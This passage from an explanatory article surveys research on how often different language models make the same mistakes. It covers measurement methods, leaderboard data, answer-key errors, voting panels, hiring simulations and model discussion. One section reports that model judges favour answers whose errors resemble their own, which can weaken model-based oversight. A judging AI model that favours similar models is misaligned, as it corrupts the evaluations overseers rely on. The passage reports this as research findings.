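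Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models tended to overestimate probabilities. Before ChatGPT, the human pattern already resembled the models' (correlation 0.87), which he takes as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training data. With only five subject categories, that figure is very uncertain. But if he is right, the shared-adviser model's assumption that an assistant's mistakes are unrelated to people's own is false. Where most people are already wrong, an assistant that makes the same mistake doesn't make the majority's answer worse, but it can't correct it either.

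## How often do different models give the same wrong answer, and why?

Checking one assistant's answer against another company's assistant is useful only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Researchers can study this without recruiting participants, because hundreds of models have been tested on the same multiple-choice exams and some organizers publish every answer. Models from different companies choose the same wrong option far more often than they would by guessing. It is harder to say how much of that overlap comes from the models and how much from the exams.

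### Three measures of shared error

Four hypothetical models take a ten-question exam with four options per question. Option A is always right, and every model gets six questions right. The table shows only their wrong answers.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4–6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | | | | | B | B | C | D |
| Model Q | | | | | C | D | B | B |
| Model R | B | C | D | | | | | D |
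| Model S | | | | | B | B | C | B |

Agreement when both are wrong is how often two models chose the same option on the questions they both missed. The correlation of errors ignores which option they chose.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that covers every question, right or wrong. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

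CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the share of all questions on which the two models gave the same answer. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has k options, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1), which is 0.41 for the models in the table. P and S gave the same answer to nine questions out of ten, so their CAPA is (0.9 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.83. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options count as similar even though their final answers differ.

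| Compared with model P | Model Q | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0% (0 of 4) | 100% (1 of 1) | 75% (3 of 4) |
| Correlation of errors | 1 | −0.25 | 1 |
| CAPA | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.83 |

P and Q always fail together but never give the same wrong answer, so a user who consulted both would see them disagree and might look further. P and S also fail together, but on three questions they give the same wrong answer, which would seem to the user like confirmation. The correlation is the same for both pairs. P and R gave the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong, but that happened only once.

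### What 349 models got wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, using data from two public leaderboards that rank models by exam score. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks among the wrong options. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate.

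The researchers also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés matched each of 30 job descriptions, for 1,800 pairs in total. They rated 450 of these pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

That figure probably overstates how much error the models share. If the person who rated a résumé was too harsh, every model appears too generous. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', even models with unrelated errors would show a correlation of 0.5.

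Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models made the most similar errors. The table shows how much each characteristic adds to agreement when both models are wrong or, for the résumés, to the correlation. The last row is the sum of the three accuracy coefficients.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not reliable) |
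| Same basic architecture | +7.6 points | no data | no data |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 |

When two models of average accuracy from different companies both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Models from the same company agreed only a few percentage points more often, so a user who switches supplier avoids only a small part of the overlap. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm, where the regression implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on about 74% of their shared errors.

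Some pairs' errors were far more alike than these characteristics predict. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of the exam's questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which is based on the other, chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both missed.

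Goel and colleagues also found that better models make more similar mistakes. In their analysis of more than 100 open-weight models, which anyone can download, a model's average CAPA with models of similar ability from other developers rose as models became more capable.

In an earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, an exam with over 12,000 questions on many subjects. For each pair of models, Bradley calculated how many standard deviations their agreement lay above the random rate. The lowest figure was 2.97 and the median was 13.15, so chance can't explain the overlap.

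But on a long exam, a small overlap can amount to many standard deviations. In the typical pair, both models missed about 4,600 of the same questions, and with that many, 13 standard deviations is only about six percentage points. Typical agreement is therefore below 20%, less than half of what Kim and colleagues found on what appears to be the same exam.

Related models can't account for the gap, because even unrelated pairs in the Hugging Face data agreed about 40% of the time. The two leaderboards may have collected answers in different ways, for example with or without having the models write out their reasoning first. If so, agreement depends on the test procedure as well as on the models.

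### Newer models

The models in these studies are now old, but newer research covers more recent ones. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models ten exams, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, this share ran from 2.1% to 46.5% among four pairs chosen to illustrate the range.

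They then corrected for tempting wrong options by using the other 36 models to estimate, for each pair, how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. They combined this estimate with the pair's own error rates to get the agreement expected by chance, and expressed the excess agreement on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

Average excess agreement was about 0.14 both among the pairs of models whose answers to open-ended requests were most similar in meaning and among the pairs whose answers were least similar. For example, if two models are each wrong 40% of the time, and their wrong answers to the same question match half the time, by chance they would give the same wrong answer in 12.5% of the cases where at least one is wrong. An excess of 0.14 raises that to about 25%.

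So two models that both compare time to a river don't necessarily miss the same science questions. But Tieman and Markou found that models shared fewer mistakes when their answers had fewer patterns of characters in common. They measured this overlap with a file-compression program, subtracting the part due to how often each character appeared. The relationship pointed in the same direction on all ten exams, but it was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after they accounted for ability and similarity of meaning.

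*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) looked at how often 67 models from 21 providers all fail on the same question. The models include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. On 330 competition problems from an exam called MATH-500, all 67 models got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. As with the three jurors in Kaniovski's example, how often pairs fail together isn't enough to determine how often the whole group does.

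In a smaller group of 15 models, Chen again found that coming from the same company made little difference to how correlated the models' errors were. On 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, the average correlation was 0.40 for models from the same company and 0.38 for models from different companies. On a mix of easier exams, the figures were 0.53 and 0.46.

The exam's format mattered more. In one comparison, Chen asked models the same 79 GPQA-Diamond questions with and without answer options. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, 10 questions had no correct answer from any model, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

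Lucky guesses probably explain much of this. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would miss a given question would be less than one in a million. A multiple-choice exam given to dozens of models can therefore fail to reveal questions that none of them can answer without guessing.

The MATH-500 figure may be somewhat unreliable, however. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, which seems low for mid-2026 models on problems written for high-school competitions. Chen's program graded the answers automatically, and an earlier version had badly misgraded some models. If the program still rejects some correct answers, a few of the 17 shared failures may not be real failures.

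### Disagreement between good models

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, seem at first to contradict all this. They stress how much models disagree. Among models that scored above 60%, any two gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, and to 17–32% on GPQA. (The bar of 60% is low by current standards, since the best model in Chen's study scored 85% on MMLU-Pro.)

But these figures count every question on which two models differ, including those that one of them got right. If two models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about half of ten-option questions. Disagreement of 16–38% is therefore less than independent errors would produce at that accuracy.

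Two such models can disagree often and still miss mostly the same questions. Suppose they disagree on 30% of questions and, like the average pair on Hugging Face, give the same answer to 42% of the questions they both miss. Then they both miss about 21% of all questions, which is about 70% of each model's errors.

Yang and Wang reanalysed an experiment on a reading programme, using eight language models to score pupils' essays that human graders had originally scored. The programme's estimated effect on the pupils' writing was 0.44 standard deviations with the human scores, and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores, depending on the model. The models' estimates varied widely, but all eight were lower than the estimate from the human scores, so averaging them would not have recovered the original result.

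*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares models that researchers use to measure properties of texts, such as sentiment. It finds that newer models from different companies agree with each other more than older ones did. On one task, counting specific items in a text, the correlation rose from 0.43 for the older pair of models to 0.75 for the newer pair. On another measure, the newer pair's correlation was still only 0.61. The study can't show whether the models have become more accurate, because it has no correct answers to compare them with.

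None of these studies reports results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, the latest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tieman and Markou's study includes versions of GPT-5.6, which are newer than the OpenAI models in Chen's study. Chen's multiple-choice results for GPQA-Diamond also leave out the newest reasoning models, because the money for the experiment ran out before those models had answered every question.

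### Is the answer key wrong?

When every model misses a question, the official answer may be wrong. Bradley found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models missed. That alone isn't strong evidence of a shared misconception, because 37 models guessing independently among ten options would all miss about one question in fifty.

On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models picked the same option that the answer key marked wrong. For six of these questions, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley points out that these cases are exceptional and that most official answers are right.

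Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, looked for errors in the answer key of MMStar, an exam of 1,500 questions about pictures. They tested only three models. When two models got the same question wrong, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. On 134 questions (8.9%), every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the official answer.

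Degtiarev and colleagues treat these 134 questions as candidates for human review. If models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong. But the key could still be wrong, since other researchers who rechecked MMStar with human annotators found errors at a similar rate.

Even a few errors in an exam's answer key can make good models look more alike than they are. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the questions on a four-option exam, and two models answer independently, choosing randomly among the incorrect options when they don't know the answer. The table shows what a researcher who trusted the key would find.

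| How often each model gives the true answer | Agreement when both are "wrong" | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.19 |

The models' real errors are independent in both rows. But as models improve, they make fewer real errors, so questions with wrong answer keys account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Good models agree on those questions because both answer correctly.

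This is a serious problem for the claim that more accurate models share more errors, and neither Kim and colleagues' measure nor CAPA corrects for it. The trend could still be real. Newer models also agree more with each other on text measures, which use no answer key, and this gives the trend some support. But the exam results would need to be checked on questions with verified answers.

### Tempting options and hard questions

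The random rates of 13% and 33% assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, but exam writers usually try to include some that look right. If three-quarters of the wrong answers to a typical four-option question went to one tempting option, two models with nothing in common would agree about 59% of the time when both were wrong, almost exactly the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm. For a ten-option question, the same calculation gives the Hugging Face average if about 64% of wrong answers go to one option.

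Bradley's results on the 160 questions that every model missed suggest that concentrations like this occur. Across those questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from 23%, about what random choice would produce, to 100%.

An option can be tempting because of how the question is written or because of something peculiar to language models. In another experiment, Bradley gave GPT-4o the answer options for nine questions without the questions, 1,200 times each and in random order. It still strongly preferred particular options. For one question, it had chosen the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, and it kept choosing that answer when the question was removed. So the wording of an option can attract a model even without the question. Comparing the models' wrong answers with those of people who took the same exam would show whether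 the same wording attracts people.

Tieman and Markou's correction accounts for tempting options, but it may remove too much. It uses the wrong answers of the other 36 models to set the normal rate of coincidence. If all language models have learned the same misconception from the internet, the correction counts that misconception as a tempting option. The corrected figure therefore measures only how much more two models resemble each other than models in general do.

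Hard questions raise the correlation between models' errors even when nothing else connects the models, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example. The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong mostly avoids this problem because it ignores questions that only one model missed. CAPA and the measure from Tieman and Markou both adjust for how often each model is wrong overall, but not for how hard each question is.

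| Study | Wrong answer keys | Tempting wrong options | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Not corrected | Not corrected | Mostly avoided |
| Goel and colleagues | Not corrected | Not corrected | Overall accuracy only |
| Bradley | Checked for seven questions | Not corrected | Mostly avoided |
| Tieman and Markou | Partly, through other models' answers | Corrected | Overall accuracy only |
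| Chen | Not corrected | Not relevant to shared failure | Not corrected |
| Degtiarev and colleagues | Flagged 134 candidates | Not corrected | Mostly avoided |

Comparisons between pairs of models on the same exam are more trustworthy than the overall level of agreement, because the answer key, options and question difficulty are the same for every pair. The exam can't easily explain why models from the same company agree more often than models of similar accuracy from different companies. It also can't easily explain why text-unicorn and Palmyra agreed on nearly every shared error when the average pair agreed on 60%. These differences are good evidence that the models themselves contribute to the agreement.

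Company and architecture account for differences of only two to eight points, though. On both leaderboards, the average pair of models from different companies exceeded the random rate by about 27 points. Most of that excess could come from the exams, or from causes that affect the whole industry.

### Possible causes

Overlapping training data is the most obvious reason that models from different companies give the same wrong answers. Companies train their models on large amounts of text from the public internet, and if that text often repeats a mistake, each model can learn it separately. Spiro's comparison of human and model forecasts similarly suggested that models had inherited human biases.

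There is little direct evidence because companies rarely disclose exactly what they train on. Bradley noticed that DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which had extra training on code, made unusual errors. One of his methods for grouping the models also showed more variety among commercial models than among open ones. He guesses that the commercial models had more varied training data.

Developers also sometimes train a model on another model's answers, and it can pick up the other model's mistakes along with its knowledge. This might explain why text-unicorn and Palmyra were so similar, but their 99.87% match is higher than the match between Meta's two related models. The developers of text-unicorn and Palmyra may instead have used the same underlying model, or the leaderboard's records may be mixed up.

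A model can influence another model without writing its training examples if developers use the first to grade the second's answers during training. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, without showing them the official answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the exam (51% to 41%).

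If developers train a model to score well with such a judge, the model may learn the judge's mistakes, though Goel and colleagues did not test this.

The evidence on preference training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people like, is mixed. Padmakumar and He's experiment suggested that it makes writing less varied, but it may not have the same effect on factual errors. In Bradley's comparison of 37 models, Meta's Llama 3 70B made errors much like other models' before Meta trained it to follow instructions, but the trained version's errors were the most unusual of all. Later training may therefore make a model's errors less like other models', unless something went wrong in that version's exam run.

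Kim and colleagues suggest that different models also give the same wrong answers because they come to represent information internally in similar ways. They cite research that translated one model's embeddings into another's, and research that found similar patterns of activity at similar depths in different networks. If two models both represent certain ideas as similar, they might well both confuse them.

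But similar training data could produce similar representations, so the representations may be part of how the data lead to shared errors rather than a separate cause. Two models could also represent what they know in the same way and still make different errors.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to train models that differ in one respect at a time. For example, they could train two small models on entirely different text, then give both the same preference training and compare their errors before and after. Studies of finished commercial models can't separate the causes because two companies' models usually differ in data, design and later training at once.

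## Does asking several models restore independence?

Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong on 10.4% of questions, so taking the majority's answer nearly halves the error rate. Suppose instead that half of each model's errors fall on the same 10% of questions, where all three fail, and that on the other 90% each model errs independently one time in nine. Each model is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong on 13.1% of questions, made up of the 10% where all three share an error and another 3.1% where at least two err by chance.

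Adding more models reduces only the 3.1%.

| Number of models | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

The 10% that remains is the shared-error floor. A panel of three models still avoids about a third of the errors that one model would make, but adding a thousand more to a panel of nine would change almost nothing. The errors in this example have a correlation of 0.44, so by the formula for effective votes, nine models carry about as much information as two independent ones.

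Real panels also have a minimum error rate. All 67 of Chen's models missed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, so no way of counting their votes could have solved those problems. A majority vote may have a higher minimum, because it can also fail when a few models are right.

### Nine models, two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how close a panel of nine language models comes to independence. The models came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "a man is playing a guitar" implies "a man is playing an instrument", but neither implies nor contradicts "a man is playing for an audience". For every pair, 100 people had already answered the same question,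 and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

The nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

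To estimate how well independent models would have done, Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three difficulty levels based on how much the human annotators disagreed. Kohli then simulated each model's answers separately, using that model's pattern of mistakes at each level. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel.

Even unanimous answers were less reliable than they would have been if the models' errors were independent. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas nine independent models of this ability would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

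The result was similar on three other tests. One used sentence pairs from a different collection, another involved choosing which of two explanations better fitted a situation, and the third involved choosing the better of two chatbot replies.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
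| Sentence pairs, second collection | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choice of explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choice of chatbot reply | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the request, reversing the order of the possible answers and making the models' replies more random hardly changed the number of effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

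Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the original nine models provided. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro made the majority vote 1.3 points more accurate, and removing any one of five other models also raised its accuracy slightly.

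Statisticians have other ways to combine votes than counting them, such as giving more weight to more accurate voters. The best method that gave stable results closed only about 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. A method that weighted models by how their errors correlated closed 21% of the gap on one test but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

### How much of this is about the test?

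Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the pairs from those that had divided human annotators most, and 36 of the 51 pairs that every model got wrong came from that third. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer on those 51 pairs. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that fewer annotators chose.

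Ambiguity can't explain most of the result, though. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. The figure was even lower in the test with chatbot replies, which has a fixed answer key instead of a human majority.

The simulation may also overstate how much the models have in common beyond the difficulty of the questions. According to Kohli, difficulty accounts for only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, or 13.5% when the simulation uses ten levels instead of three. But those levels measure what people find difficult. A sentence pair that is easy for people but hard for language models would count as easy, and the models' failures on it would look like dependence.

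The comparison with the best single model is somewhat unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified that model after seeing the results. The best model was Qwen3-32B on the first collection of sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the choice of chatbot replies. Someone who picked one of the nine models at random would have been right 67.5% of the time on the first collection, which is 4.5 percentage points less than the panel.

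People's errors are not independent either. Kohli randomly drew ten of the 100 human answers to each question and calculated that they were worth 5.79 effective votes on the first collection, and 4.78 and 4.03 on the next two tests. Ten models as correlated as Kohli's nine would be worth about 2.2 effective votes.

I wouldn't conclude that a human panel is more than twice as good. The human majority defined the correct answer, so only the models could be marked wrong for a mistake that most of them shared. Careless slips also make people's errors less correlated without making anyone more accurate. Kohli also drew the ten answers separately for each question, so they don't represent ten actual people who might have had the same training or read the same newspaper.

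### When a panel beats its members

Other researchers have had better results with panels. In a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, panels of small models from different companies outperformed a single large model at judging other models' answers. According to Kohli, the results differ because those researchers compared panels with the average judge, while *Nine Judges* also compares them with the best judge.

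Panels should do better when the answers are numbers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Schoenegger and others in which pooling models' numerical forecasts improved accuracy, as it does with people. Part of this benefit is guaranteed by the diversity prediction theorem, which states that the squared error of an average forecast can't exceed the average squared error of the individual forecasts, however strongly those errors correlate. A majority vote has no such guarantee, as the worst of Kaniovski's juries shows.

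In an earlier study, *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (2024), Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and some smaller language models judge whether financial texts were positive, negative or neutral. Taking a majority vote barely improved accuracy, and the researchers inferred that the models were not independent. But a small gain can also occur because weaker models outvote stronger ones that are right. Kaniovski's best jury had correlated errors and still beat every juror in it, which contradicts the researchers' claim that a majority should not do better than its best member without independence.

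### Errors rescued and correct answers lost

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, separates these two effects for a panel of two models, one more accurate than the other. Each model answers every question many times, and the most common answer overall wins. Four things can then happen. The vote may rescue a question that only the weaker model gets right, or lose one that only the stronger model gets right. It may also repair a question that both models get wrong, or spoil one that both get right. The panel's gain over the stronger model is

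gain = α × r − γ × d + β × z − κ × c

Here r is the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, d the share that only the stronger gets right, z the share both get wrong and c the share both get right. The Greek letters give the proportion of each group on which the vote changes the outcome.

This formula is true by definition, but two further facts make it informative. First, d equals r plus the difference in accuracy between the models, so a weaker partner always puts more correct answers at risk than the number of errors it could fix. Second, the last two terms were tiny. Correcting questions that both models had missed added less than 0.12 percentage points to accuracy on average. Voting almost never reduced the error rate below the rate of errors the two models shared.

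Ali tested ten open-weight models of similar size, each of which answered every question 24 times. The weaker model in each of the 45 pairs had 40% of the vote, so it could outvote the stronger model only when the stronger model's 24 answers differed. On 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam, the combined vote was right on 34% of the questions that only the weaker model got right, and wrong on 16.5% of those that only the stronger model got right.

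To see what those rates imply, suppose the stronger model is right on 700 of 1,000 questions and the weaker one on 680, including 80 that the stronger one misses. The vote corrects about 27 of those 80 errors and loses about 17 of the 100 questions that only the stronger model gets right, so the panel gains about 10 correct answers. If the weaker model is right on only 600 questions, again including 80 that the stronger one misses, there are 180 questions that only the stronger model gets right. The vote then loses about 30 of those and still corrects about 27 errors, so the stronger model would have done slightly better alone.

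On the exam itself, 20 of the 45 pairs scored higher than their stronger member, by up to 2.7 points. The better of the two most accurate models scored 69.0% alone, and the two together scored 70.8% with equal votes. On GPQA Diamond, only 11 pairs gained. The third test had 98 digital forensics questions, which required the models to investigate disk images and network records with software tools. Only 7 pairs gained there, and the average pair lost 3.5 points. Most of the models were much weaker than the best one at this task, and for 35 of the 45 pairs, none of the vote weightings Ali tried produced a gain.

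Ali also tried to predict which pairs would gain before combining their votes, using each model's accuracy, the overlap between their correct answers, and the rescue and loss rates from the first exam. The predictions ranked the pairs well on the forensic questions (a rank correlation of 0.84) and moderately well on GPQA Diamond (0.51). On GPQA Diamond, however, predicting no gain for any pair would have produced a smaller error than the method did. The method seems better at identifying promising pairs than at forecasting how much they will gain. All 45 pairs came from the same ten models, so other models might behave differently.

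The plain correlation between two models' errors barely predicted the gains, explaining at most 9% of their variation. A low correlation may just mean that one model is much weaker, because two models with unequal accuracy can't have perfectly correlated errors. Ali got better predictions on SuperGPQA by dividing the correlation by the highest value the two accuracies allow.

### A limit on large panels

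Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a shared-error floor for panels of any size. In their model of true-or-false questions, every question gives each language model a hidden score, and the model answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold. The score has two parts:

score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

U is the same for all the models and represents how easy the question is for them as a group. Each model has its own ξ, independent of the rest. Both follow a bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between two models' scores.

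As the panel grows, the individual parts average out but U remains. If U is low enough, each model is more likely to be wrong than right, and the majority of a very large panel will be wrong. For models that are each right with probability α, this happens on a share of questions equal to

floor = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. The formula gives these floors for models that are each right 80% of the time:

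| Correlation of hidden scores (ρ) | Error rate of an unlimited panel |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 9.2% |
| 0.6 | 13.9% |
| 1 | 20% |

Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers would do better under these assumptions.

We can compare the formula's prediction with the nine judges' results. Their average accuracy was 67.5%, and at that accuracy an error correlation of 0.391 corresponds to a hidden correlation of about 0.59. (The correlation between right-or-wrong answers is always lower than the one between the underlying scores.) The formula gives an error floor of about 28%, so even an unlimited panel of such models would be right only about 72% of the time, and the actual panel was right 72.0% of the time. The match is probably partly luck, since Kohli's questions had three possible answers and some pairs of models were much more alike than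 others, but it suggests that the panel had already reached its limit.

Choosing different models might help even if adding more does not. Turkmen and colleagues prove that when errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors correlate, a less accurate model can be the better addition if it provides information that the others lack.

They measure this with mutual information, which is how much seeing the models' answers reduces uncertainty about the truth. Their method starts with the most informative model, then keeps adding whichever model contributes the most new information given the answers already available, until the budget runs out. A near copy of a model already on the panel adds almost no new information, however accurate it is.

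On medical exam questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, this method did better than choosing the most accurate models. In one example, a panel with an average accuracy of 72% correctly answered a question about how nerve cells transport material, while a panel of mostly GPT models, with an average accuracy of 81%, got it wrong.

Turkmen and colleagues chose models by their measured answers rather than by who made them, so their result is consistent with Kohli's finding that variety of companies didn't help. Selecting models this way requires a set of questions with known answers that resemble the ones people will ask, which most users don't have.

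### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Software engineers had a similar idea long before language models. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that programs written separately failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers who share a training background or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. It also notes Hatton's later argument that several versions can be worth having even if their failures aren't independent.

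Language models make extra versions cheap. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then combined the rest in groups of three or five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. (Only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test, so the 0.88 probably excludes the unusual inputs or counts tests one by one.)

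Voting among five programs written by several models achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced, compared with 24% when one model wrote all five. Switching programming languages helped a little, and asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

The programs' failures overlapped most on inputs at the edge of what the problem allowed, such as the largest permitted number. Programmers are also most likely to overlook these cases. The researchers also read the faulty code and found that programs that failed different tests often contained the same mistake.

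Better models tended to make more similar mistakes on exams, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. The weaker models may all produce the same generic solution. Wrong answer keys on the exams may also explain part of the contrast, because Nogueira and colleagues checked their tests against solutions written by people.

### What happens to job applicants?

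In the voting examples, somebody combines the models' answers. In hiring, each employer acts on its own model's rating, and it matters to applicants whether all the employers reject the same people.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with résumé ratings from 20 models. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every employer had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

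Random ranking is a poor standard of comparison, because good employers should agree that some applicants don't fit the job. If all 20 employers had ranked the applicants perfectly, they would have interviewed the same quarter of them, and the other 75% would have got no interviews. The same would happen if every employer used the same model, whether its ranking was good or bad. With a mixture of models, only 20% got no interviews, though the simulation can't show how many of them deserved one.

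Kim and colleagues also ran a more realistic version in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs and each employer hired one person. Because the number of hires was fixed, shared ratings could affect only who was hired and for which job. When every employer used the same randomly chosen model, the best applicants were less likely to be hired than in the other markets that used language models. The best applicants did best when employers used the latest model from each company. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection, but their better individual judgment outweighed the loss of variety.

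Shared models had some advantages for applicants too. Those who got offers tended to get several, so they could choose a job they liked. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of being hired when all employers used the same model, but raised it about sevenfold when employers ranked applicants at random. People who lack the time to apply everywhere are therefore at less of a disadvantage when employers share a model.

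Shared bias is harder to defend. If one employer undervalues a group and another doesn't, members of that group can still find work. According to *Monocultural Biases* (2026), discrimination before language models varied widely between firms, while language models could spread the same biases across the whole labour market. In tests of models' hiring decisions, 17.3% of applicants were rejected by every employer, compared with 5.6% for base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

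### Can models correct one another by talking?

When models discuss a question, their answers become less independent because each model's input includes the others' responses. But discussion also allows a point found by one model to reach the rest, which voting does not.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues put three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in a simulated chat room. In one task, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in each of 14 photographs of jars, which held between 38 and 589 disks. Each model first gave its own estimate with a short reason. The models then exchanged messages averaging seven words for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on a number.

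The estimate the three models agreed on after discussion was more accurate than the average of their opening estimates, with the squared error on a logarithmic scale falling from 0.195 to 0.164. Each model then privately gave a final estimate, and these were more accurate than the opening ones (0.159 compared with 0.230). Showing the models one another's numbers without letting them talk also helped, but less.

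Expressed as a ratio, the typical error of the three-model average was a factor of about 2.8, and discussion reduced it to about 2.5. The estimates were still poor. For a jar of 100 disks, the group's estimate might be 250 or 40.

In another task, the models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Reviewers had accepted half of them for talks and rejected the other half. Discussion again brought the ratings closer to the reviewers' decisions than averaging did. It also improved forecasts of matches at the 2026 football World Cup, whose results the models couldn't have seen.

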